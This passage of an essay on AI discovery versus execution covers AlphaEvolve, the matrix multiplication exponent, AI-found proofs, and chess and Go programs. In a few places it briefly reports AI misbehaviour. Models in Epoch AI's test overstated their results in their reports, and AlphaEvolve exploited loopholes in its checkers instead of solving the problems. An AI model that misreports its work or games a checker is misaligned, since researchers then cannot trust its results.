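The argument from the universality of brains has the same gap, since it doesn't tell us which program a particular brain runs.

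### Whether execution is the easy part

A language model can be better at discovering rules than at executing them, or the reverse. The models of 2023 could propose rules that they couldn't reliably apply, and GPT-5.6 Sol found the rules of most games but needed a program to make full use of them. Conversely, GPT-5 could follow instructions for more than 2,000 steps in 2025, yet its successor GPT-5.5 scored below 1 percent on games that people can solve. Poor memory probably accounts for some of that failure, so the computer in Deutsch's washing machine, which executes almost perfectly and discovers nothing, is a clearer example of execution without discovery.

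Both sides in the dispute about minds tend to treat execution as the easy part. The standard definition of a mechanical method encourages this, because it requires the right result only if nobody makes an error. That simplification is more reasonable for a machine that follows a table than for a brain or a neural network, which has to learn to follow instructions and sometimes fails. In the running sum, a model could know every step and have access to the whole record, and still make errors because of what the record contained. So the claim that a mind can run any program given enough time and memory leaves out reliability.

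Repeating each step and taking the majority result improves reliability only if the mistakes are independent. Sinha and colleagues had models answer several times and took the most common answer, but this helped only marginally, perhaps because a model tends to make the same mistakes each time. People can also check a calculation by a different method, but someone has to think of that method.

A person or model that can state a procedure exactly can write it as a program for a computer to run, as the models did for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Even a person or model that is bad at execution can therefore get long calculations done with little effort. Discovery has no equally easy substitute, since blind search usually takes far too long.

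## Algorithms and proofs discovered by AI

A search for programs can be much faster than blind search if a language model suggests which programs to try. AI companies have used language models to find new algorithms and proofs since 2023. At first the models worked within searches that people set up for them, and in 2026 they worked mostly from single prompts.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-documented system of the first kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe in detail. The user supplies a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also supplies a checker that runs any version of the program and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

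1. It picks one program from a database of earlier attempts as the parent, and several others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, along with any background the user has provided.
3. A language model responds with an edit, which lists lines to remove from the parent and lines to put in their place.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the checker, starting with easy tests so that bad programs waste little time.
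5. It stores the new program in the database, which favors high scores but also preserves variety, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

Two language models proposed the edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones. Levin's search also tests programs with a checker, but it gives all programs of the same length equal time, whereas a language model mostly proposes edits that a programmer might try.

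The evolving program can search for the answer instead of being the answer. To find ways of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), AlphaEvolve improved a search program that began as a standard method of numerical optimization. After 15 edits, the program chose its starting values differently, added random noise, and pushed its results toward whole numbers and halves, which the checker could verify exactly.

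### Seven products instead of eight

Suppose we want to multiply a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each entry of the answer combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second, so the top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The full answer has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and the ordinary method uses eight multiplications to find it.

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications of numbers. The first matrix has entries a, b, c, d and the second has entries e, f, g, h, both listed row by row.

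| Product | In the example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (a + d)(e + h) | 5 × 13 | 65 |
| (c + d)e | 7 × 5 | 35 |
| a(f − h) | 1 × (−2) | −2 |
| d(g − e) | 4 × 2 | 8 |
| (a + b)h | 3 × 8 | 24 |
| (c − a)(e + f) | 2 × 11 | 22 |
| (b − d)(g + h) | (−2) × 15 | −30 |

Additions and subtractions then give all four entries:

65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, −2 + 24 = 22,
35 + 8 = 43, 65 − 35 − 2 + 22 = 50.

As with Karatsuba's trick, anyone can follow these steps, and they also work on blocks. A 4 by 4 matrix consists of four 2 by 2 blocks, so multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49 products instead of 64. Multiplying two n by n matrices takes about n^(log₂7), or n^2.807, products instead of n³.

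AlphaEvolve found a method that multiplies 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 scalar multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's algorithm. Earlier methods also used fewer than 49, but they did not work on blocks, so they could not speed up the multiplication of larger matrices. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's method the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years.

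According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), multiplying n × n matrices by using AlphaEvolve's new method on blocks takes about n^2.792 steps, and AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 of the 54 matrix sizes it tried, matched it for 38 and fell short on two. The exponent of 2.792 wasn't a record, since mathematicians had got below 2.78 in 1979 by less direct means.

### What the search loses without its parts

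Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and gave each version the same computing budget for the matrix problem. One version removed evolution by putting the original program in every prompt instead of the best programs so far. Another used only a small language model. Others left out the background information or allowed changes to only one function of the program. All did significantly worse than the full system.

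The version without evolution shows that the search needs to keep partial successes and build on them, as well as make good guesses. It can then find a long program a few bits at a time. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) tested this more closely in a similar system. Hiding the scores from the language model did little harm as long as the prompt still contained the best programs, but performance collapsed when the prompt contained randomly chosen programs with their scores. Seeing good programs evidently helped the model more than seeing scores did.

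The effect of the stronger model is harder to measure. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small models, needed millions of suggestions, and did not benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of suggestions. A thousandfold reduction is equivalent to about 10 bits of search, but it isn't due to the stronger models alone, because AlphaEvolve also has richer prompts and can change whole files.

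### From 2.37 to 9/4

The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that the number of steps can approach for large n × n matrices. Strassen's method gives an upper bound of 2.807, and the exponent can't be less than 2 because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, although Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) remarked that opinions on this depended on a sense of how the world should be.

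In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (August 2026), Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues used AI to lower the exponent slightly. Every improvement of the previous 40 years had relied on the laser method, which in its latest form requires adjusting many numbers to get the best result. The researchers reformulated the problem so that they could adjust 7 million numbers instead of about 25,000. This and a better optimization program lowered the exponent by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the program, which brought the total reduction to 0.000162.

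On October 2, OpenAI released a proof by its AI that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Four days later, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) reported a further gain of 0.000018 from the laser method. The table shows some of the main results.

| Year | Found by | Exponent at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 |
| 1979 | Bini and others | 2.7799 |
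| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.375477 |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.3729 |
| 2025 | Alman and others | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | Zadeh | 2.371160 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 |

From 1990 to 2025, researchers lowered the exponent by 0.004. OpenAI's result lowered it by 0.121, about 29 times as much. Ignoring constant factors, Zadeh's improvement saves about one step in 4,000 on matrices with a million rows, while OpenAI's makes the multiplication about five times as fast.

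More searching with the older methods would probably never have reached an exponent of 9/4. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a wide class of variations on Coppersmith and Winograd's approach could not bring the exponent below 2.3078. AlphaEvolve searched for the best numbers within a representation that people had chosen, and the large gain came from abandoning that representation.

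### Using the gap between two products

OpenAI's proof started from the multiplication of polynomials, which are expressions such as 3 + 2z + 5z². It showed that a faster method for multiplying matrices exists but did not write one out. Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) and Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) had each given an explicit algorithm by the end of October.

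The first part of Pass's version requires only school algebra. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial A by each of c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on. We can do this with c multiplications if we first form the combinations

E₁ = P₁ − zP₂, E₂ = P₂ − zP₃, and so on up to E_c = P_c − zP_(c+1).

We multiply each of these by A, then add AE₁, zAE₂, z²AE₃ and so on. Everything in the middle cancels, which leaves

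AP₁ − z^c AP_(c+1).

If c is large enough, these two products involve different powers of z, so we can read off AP₁. Since AE₁ = AP₁ − zAP₂, we can then work out AP₂, and so on. This saves one multiplication, but each E has one more coefficient than each P, and the extra length cancels the saving.

The gain comes from the gap between the two products, where all the coefficients are zero. We can hide one coefficient of another polynomial, Q, in each E, so that part of AQ appears in the gap. (A bookkeeping symbol keeps it separate from the other products.) This gives c + 2 results for c multiplications, though one of them is only partial, and the E's don't get any longer. Repeating the trick with more variables multiplies the gain, and further steps turn it into a scheme like Strassen's for multiplying matrices in blocks. The exponent can then come as close as we like to

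(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is 2.367, lower than any value achieved in 40 years of work on the laser method. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 9/4. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", which means its constant factors are too large for it to be practical.

Using the gap resembles coloring the mutilated checkerboard, because nobody was interested in the empty positions until somebody had a use for them. Unlike BACON's programmers, OpenAI could not have tailored its model to the solution, because nobody knew the solution.

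### Why 9/4 is the limit

On November 24 OpenAI released a 111-page proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, rather than the expected 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument, which is a proof by contradiction. If some algorithm had a lower exponent, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The networks would eventually become smaller than the minimum size established by another proof released the same day, so no such algorithm exists. A version of the result in the proof-checking language Lean confirms the exponent.

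The theorem also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n by n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 4 by 4 matrices that means at least 12, far fewer than AlphaEvolve's 48, so the theorem doesn't show whether AlphaEvolve's method is the best possible.

A system like AlphaEvolve can find a better algorithm and show that it works, but it can't prove on its own that there isn't an even better one. Failed attempts don't prove this, however many there are, because a proof must cover all possible algorithms, including those nobody has thought of.

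### Hundreds of results from single prompts

In early October, OpenAI released the matrix results as part of a collection of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 results that solve or make progress on open problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt. Maier notes that OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error.

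About one problem in 11 therefore led to a result. The number of problems attempted matters because we can't judge how reliable a discoverer is from its successes alone. In the summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented ten solutions by an earlier model and put the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000 in tokens. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, took this to be the cost of each solution and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

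A success rate of one in 11 on open problems is still remarkable, but some of the problems may have been easier than they looked. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expects language models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. Karatsuba's multiplication method is one such solution, found by a person.

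In July, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. HAWK was not yet in use, and experts had reviewed it for two years without finding the weakness. The work took 60 hours and, according to Willison, about $100,000 worth of tokens. One prompt included a reminder that the researchers were "not looking for low hanging fruit".

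The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the work needed to break a key. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key, for example, reduces the work from about 2^128 steps to about 2^64. An attacker who knew only the old method would need a computer 18 billion billion times as fast to match this, so it makes little sense to call the advantage a difference in speed.

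### Many cheap attempts or a few good ones

A defender of the speed-and-memory view might reply that a weaker model could have made the same discoveries with more attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a strong model costs $30 per attempt and succeeds 10 percent of the time, while a weak one costs $1 and succeeds 1 percent of the time. For $30, the weak model gets 30 attempts and has a 26 percent chance of solving the problem, which makes it the better choice. If it succeeds only 0.1 percent of the time, that chance falls to 3 percent, and the strong model is better. For hard problems, the weak model is roughly as good a buy only if its price is lower by the same factor as its success rate. This comparison holds only if a checker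 can pick out the right answer.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) compared a strong and a cheap language model in AlphaEvolve. The strong model cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. On a fairly simple problem about functions that overlap with shifted copies of themselves, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but its lower price more than made up for this. Running the cheap model many times was the most economical way to beat the best published result, at a total cost of a few dollars.

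On a harder problem, however, the weaker model never reached the most elaborate solutions. A mixture of models sometimes did better than the strong model alone, perhaps because the weaker model produced different approaches.

Other studies suggest that a weak model can achieve good results if people design the search well. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and performed well for its cost with freely available models. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) tested models that improve the software around a coding agent. A 20-billion-parameter model achieved the same gains as the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the researchers had prescribed how to diagnose failures and test each change, so the smaller model did not have to invent a procedure for making improvements.

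### A hint worth more than further attempts

One experiment by Georgiev and colleagues shows how much a little information can help. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. For a plane with q² points, where q is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to leave about q^(3/2) points out of the set.

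When AlphaEvolve wasn't told what size was possible, it left out only about q log q points, while the best known sets leave out about q^(3/2). If q is 10,201, for example, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about a million, ignoring constant factors. The researchers then ran the experiment again and told AlphaEvolve that a set of the best known size was possible, but not how to build one. It immediately found much smaller sets, and eventually matched the best known size in several different ways.

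The hint indicated only that the system's current approach was far from the best, without adding speed, memory, or any step of the construction. The news that Karatsuba had found a multiplication method faster than n² may have helped later inventors of such methods in the same way.

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. They conclude that it excels at finding the right combination of standard ideas but is probably the wrong tool for problems that require deep new insights. This fits its result on matrix multiplication, where it improved the fifth digit of the exponent.

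### What training adds to sampling

The same question arises about how companies train their models. In one common method, a model attempts many problems with known answers, and training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained this way with the base models they started from. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when each had many attempts.

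Yue and colleagues found that the base models already produced the same lines of reasoning as the trained models, only less often. Training often reduced the range of problems a model could solve at all. All six training algorithms they tested gave similar results. But a model could learn new kinds of reasoning from examples produced by a stronger model.

Others have challenged these conclusions. Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied in 2025 that a base model given many attempts often reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they required the reasoning to be correct too, the trained models kept their advantage no matter how many attempts both had. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for longer on more varied tasks and reported that it solved some problems the base model failed every time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in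 LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can enable a model to solve problems its base model can't, if the training problems are presented in a planned order.

If Yue and colleagues are right about a given model, the training only made good solutions more likely, without making any new ones possible. That is still an improvement in discovery, because a base model that could find a proof once in a billion attempts would be no use to a mathematician, even though the proof is in some sense already among its possible outputs.

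The studies of weak and trained models mostly involve problems that at least one available model could solve, so they don't show whether a weaker model would have found the 9/4 method after a million attempts. It would have failed if it kept returning to the laser method, but it might have succeeded if it tried polynomials once in a thousand attempts and could complete the rest of the proof.

### Failures in AI research

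Language models have done much worse on some research questions about AI itself. The clearest case is in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their reports.

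Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of discovery. Even with that information, they didn't fully solve the task.

Kirgis and colleagues had reported similar failures in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents two research questions that researchers had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Writing and running an experiment's code is closer to execution, while deciding what to test and what the results mean is closer to discovery.

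With only three tasks, models that succeed on one research question in 11, as OpenAI's did on open problems in mathematics, would fail all three about 75 percent of the time. But in Epoch's case people had already developed a good method, so the models were looking for something known to exist, which isn't true of every open problem.

### Whether a checker explains the difference

Models may do better in mathematics because a computer can check a proof. AlphaEvolve's record supports this, because it has also succeeded in AI engineering when results were easy to check. It found a better way to divide up the matrix calculations used in training Gemini, where a computer could measure the speed of each version. The change made that part of the software 23 percent faster on average and cut total training time by 1 percent. Novikov and colleagues excluded tasks that require manual experiments.

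Epoch's task also had a checker, since anyone can train a model with a new method and measure how much it improves. That is how Epoch could express the results as percentages, but each check cost more. If an experiment costs $100, for example, $5,000 pays for 50, enough to search fewer than six bits of possibilities, while AlphaEvolve typically tests thousands of programs. When checks are expensive, a researcher has to guess well from the start, as people can when they have learned from earlier experiments which ideas are likely to work.

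Proofs don't fit the simple explanation perfectly either. Lean can check whether a complete proof is correct, but not whether an incomplete idea is promising. For the ten results of the summer, OpenAI's model wrote the Lean version only after it had found the argument, so it had to judge for itself which ideas to pursue. In mathematics, a model can check each step by reasoning, without waiting for an experiment. In AI research, however, a convincing argument for a new method can easily be wrong, and the overstated reports in Epoch's test suggest that the models didn't allow for this.

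Someone also has to make the checker, which can require as much insight as the search. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in a checker instead of solving the problem. For example, if the checker tested a condition only at certain points, the system might find a function that satisfied it there and nowhere else. In a problem about cylinders that all have to touch one another, a score based on the distances between them worked better than the more obvious score, the number that touched, because it also rewarded near misses.

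Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it could set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied how experts use AlphaEvolve, describes people who spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. In DeepMind's diagram of the system, a human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". People still do much of the discovery when a good score is hard to find.

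## What the finder keeps once others can follow

Once someone has found a procedure, others can usually learn it in a small fraction of the time it took to find. Karatsuba took several days to find his multiplication method, and Kolmogorov explained it at one meeting of his seminar. Researchers had been trying for more than 50 years to lower the exponent of matrix multiplication when OpenAI got it down to 9/4, and within a month Pass and Shpilka had each proved the result again.

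On this evidence, a mind better at discovery would not stay ahead for long if it published its results. But people can copy a procedure without understanding it, and learning one discovery may not help them make the next one.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that the program uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

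AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Before it moves, the program explores many possible continuations and chooses the one it rates best. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with ones it rejected. If z⁺ stands for the numbers at some step of the chosen line and z⁻ for those at the same step of a rejected line, they looked for a list of weights v such that

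v · z⁺ > v · z⁻ at every step,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the lists had only three numbers, and the chosen line gave (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 1), while the rejected line gave (2, 4, 3) and then (3, 4, 2). The weights (0, 1, 0) would do, since 5 is more than 4 and 6 is more than 4. The researchers kept the weights as small as possible, so that each v would represent a single idea. They call such a v a concept.

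Many of these concepts were already familiar to chess players, or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not learned a given concept and trained it on positions that illustrated the concept. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. A second test removed 27.1 percent of the rest because AlphaZero's games accounted for them no better than human games did, leaving fewer than two in 100 of the original concepts.

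The first test also shows how much training a teacher can save a student program. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student played new positions of the same kind as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each first looked for the best move in 12 or 16 positions, four per concept. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new positions that involved the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

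| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it farther up the board, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position, so White could give up the queen (valued at nine points) for a bishop and a knight (six points together) and still be better off. Without the pawn's advance, White would be lost. Any beginner could play the bishop move if told to, but wouldn't know what to do next.

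The grandmasters evidently learned something they could apply to new positions, though they still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and the evidence is thin. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5 percent of the time. The players may also have improved only because the lessons prompted them to look for stranger moves. And because the final test covered only concepts they had studied, it doesn't show whether they became better at finding new ones.

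Some of what a program has learned may be harder to teach. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different neural network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent. Schut and colleagues found their concepts in the late layers of AlphaZero, so deep layers may still contain ideas that people can learn from examples, even when nobody can describe them well.

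### Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go provides evidence from many more players. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would have played its most famous move, move 37 of the second game.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analyzes more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It uses a superhuman program to compare each player's chance of winning after the move they made with their chance after moves the program would have made, which required 58 billion simulated game patterns. Professionals made significantly better decisions once superhuman programs existed. They also played more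 moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

An unusual move copied from a program would also count as new, so the rise in novelty doesn't by itself show that people were inventing more. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo's successor much more often since such programs became public in 2017.

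The timing suggests that people needed more than AlphaGo's example. Anyone could replay its 2016 games against Lee, but players improved only when they could use a program to analyze their own positions. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of professionals' moves stayed fairly stable until a free program appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and leveled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Korean players in the army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while their peers did, which is good evidence that the program caused the improvement.

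People are still far behind. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human player has reached an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version, reached 5,185. On the Elo scale, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to win a share of games equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

With a rating difference of 1,285 points, the weaker player would be expected to win about one game in 1,600. The exact figure is unreliable because AlphaGo Zero got its rating by playing other programs, but the gap is clearly very large.

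Go requires discovery more often than multiplication does. Once Karatsuba had found his method, anyone could use it on any pair of numbers. But a Go game soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before, and the player has to find a good move for it. Knowing which moves AlphaGo played in other games helps only a little. A better finder therefore keeps most of its advantage in Go even if all its games are public.

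The finder can also keep improving while others study its games. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that in 2017 AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0. A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing itself, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

### Checking, following and understanding a proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, all the function's nontrivial zeros lie on a single line, which limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge posted a four-page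 note but no paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in the language Lean, in 175,187 files.

A day later, volunteers had confirmed that it was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that the proof meets:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
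2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried it.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one, as two independent tools confirmed.
4. Every step is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Only the first condition requires anyone to understand the hypothesis. The other three are a matter of execution, which computers do very reliably.

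In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes a separate check he ran at the University of Waterloo, which covered the hypothesis and its extension to a wider family of functions and found no errors. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines and a more readable version in about 300,000. Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland of MIT each checked the shorter version, and six checkers accepted it in Rubinstein's run.

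A person would take much longer to follow the proof step by step. Someone who read one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need 16 years for the original version and 26 days for the short one. A single line of Lean can stand for many small inferences, so working through them all would take even longer. But a patient person could do it in principle, just as they could run any program by hand.

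Even this reader might not understand why the proof works. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for mathematicians with the help of three AI systems, and by November 22 it had reached 265 pages. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from two estimates and a main inequality, which puts an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. The guide does not prove this inequality but reduces it to 13 simpler hypotheses. It proves none of these outright and takes some of what it needs from the Lean code. So mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before anyone outside Anthropic could fully explain why.

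A mathematician who trusts the checkers can use the theorem at once. For example, many published results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis are now proven. But using the method on a different problem requires knowing which of the ideas in the 76,000 lines the proof depends on. Until other people work that out, whoever understands the proof best has a head start on the next problem.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

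Many mathematicians value a proof mainly for this kind of understanding. William Thurston wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce "is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026). On September 11, 2026, before the Riemann proof, 25 Fields Medalists made a similar point in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a statement that one of them published on his blog (Tao, 2026). They accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but say that AI companies harm mathematics by using such problems as a benchmark.

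*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) ("25 Fields medalists issue joint warning"), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, explains the medalists' reasoning. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign that someone had found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea until it could go into a textbook, which sometimes took decades. The medalists call problem-solving only a tool and a proxy for understanding. They worry that if machines produce answers ever faster, the ideas will not spread.

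*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed the statement within a week. It also includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding changes. No single mathematician can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of thousands of pages, and he expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs as they do this one. This seems likely to work for many proofs, and it supports his view that outsiders quickly re-proved the matrix result. It may work less well if proofs arrive faster than people can study them.

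Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests that good "motivated explanations" should earn academic credit comparable to what mathematicians have traditionally received for proving open problems. His proposal treats explaining a proof as an achievement separate from finding it.

People may also lose something when they receive a result instead of looking for it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove a case of Fermat's last theorem when he was about 11. He wrote down the cubes and took the differences between neighbors, then the differences between those, and so on:

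1, 8, 27, 64, 125
7, 19, 37, 61
12, 18, 24
6, 6

He found that repeatedly taking the differences between successive nth powers eventually gives n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For cubes that is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. He did not prove the theorem, and Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but he says he learned a lot from the attempt. He could have read the rule in a book in a minute, but then he would not have practiced looking for such rules. The medalists likewise argue that teachers set problems so that students develop the abilities they need for research.

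### Plans for an air conditioner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, uses the air conditioner to show that people can build something without understanding why it works. He argues that people of an earlier age could not have foreseen the device, and that even if someone sent back plans detailed enough for their craftsmen to build it, they could not have told why it would cool a room.

An air conditioner's pump compresses a gas, which makes the gas hot. The gas flows through an outdoor coil, where it gives off heat to the air and turns into a liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into an indoor coil, where the lower pressure lets it evaporate and take heat from the room. The pump draws the gas back and compresses it again. Plans for an air conditioner would show the pipes, the pump and the valve. People a thousand years ago knew from porous water jars that evaporation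 cools things, but they did not know how pressure changes the temperature at which a liquid boils, so the plans would have given them no reason to expect cold air.

People who built a cooling machine from someone else's plans would feel the cold and know that it worked, and they could build more from the same plans. But if the gas leaked out, they would not know what to replace it with, and they would probably not realize that the same machine can heat a house if it runs in reverse.

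In practice they could hardly build it, since they had no electric motors, airtight metal pipes or suitable gases, and would need plans for making each one. Yudkowsky sets these difficulties aside in his example, but they are another reason execution can be harder than it sounds.

Deutsch could fairly reply that people a thousand years ago had the same kind of brain as modern engineers but lacked knowledge that a teacher could have given them in a few lessons. The example therefore shows that people can be unable to predict an invention they would understand once it was explained, but not that a superior mind would have ideas we could never understand.

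Some discoveries may have no explanation much shorter than the calculation that produced them. Computers have worked out the best move in every chess position with seven or fewer pieces by calculating backwards from all the possible endings, and stored the results in tables. In a few of these positions, the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate, and experts can see no plan behind most of those moves. The finder still keeps no advantage, since anyone who has the tables can play these positions perfectly.

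### How long a lead lasts

Suppose that one side makes a new discovery every d days, and everyone else needs c days to learn each one. On average, the finder is then ahead by

c / d discoveries.

The finder's lead can last even when each discovery is easy to follow. If discoveries come every 30 days and others need six days to catch up, the finder is ahead for only six days in 30. If discoveries come every three days and others still need six days to learn each one, the finder is always two discoveries ahead.

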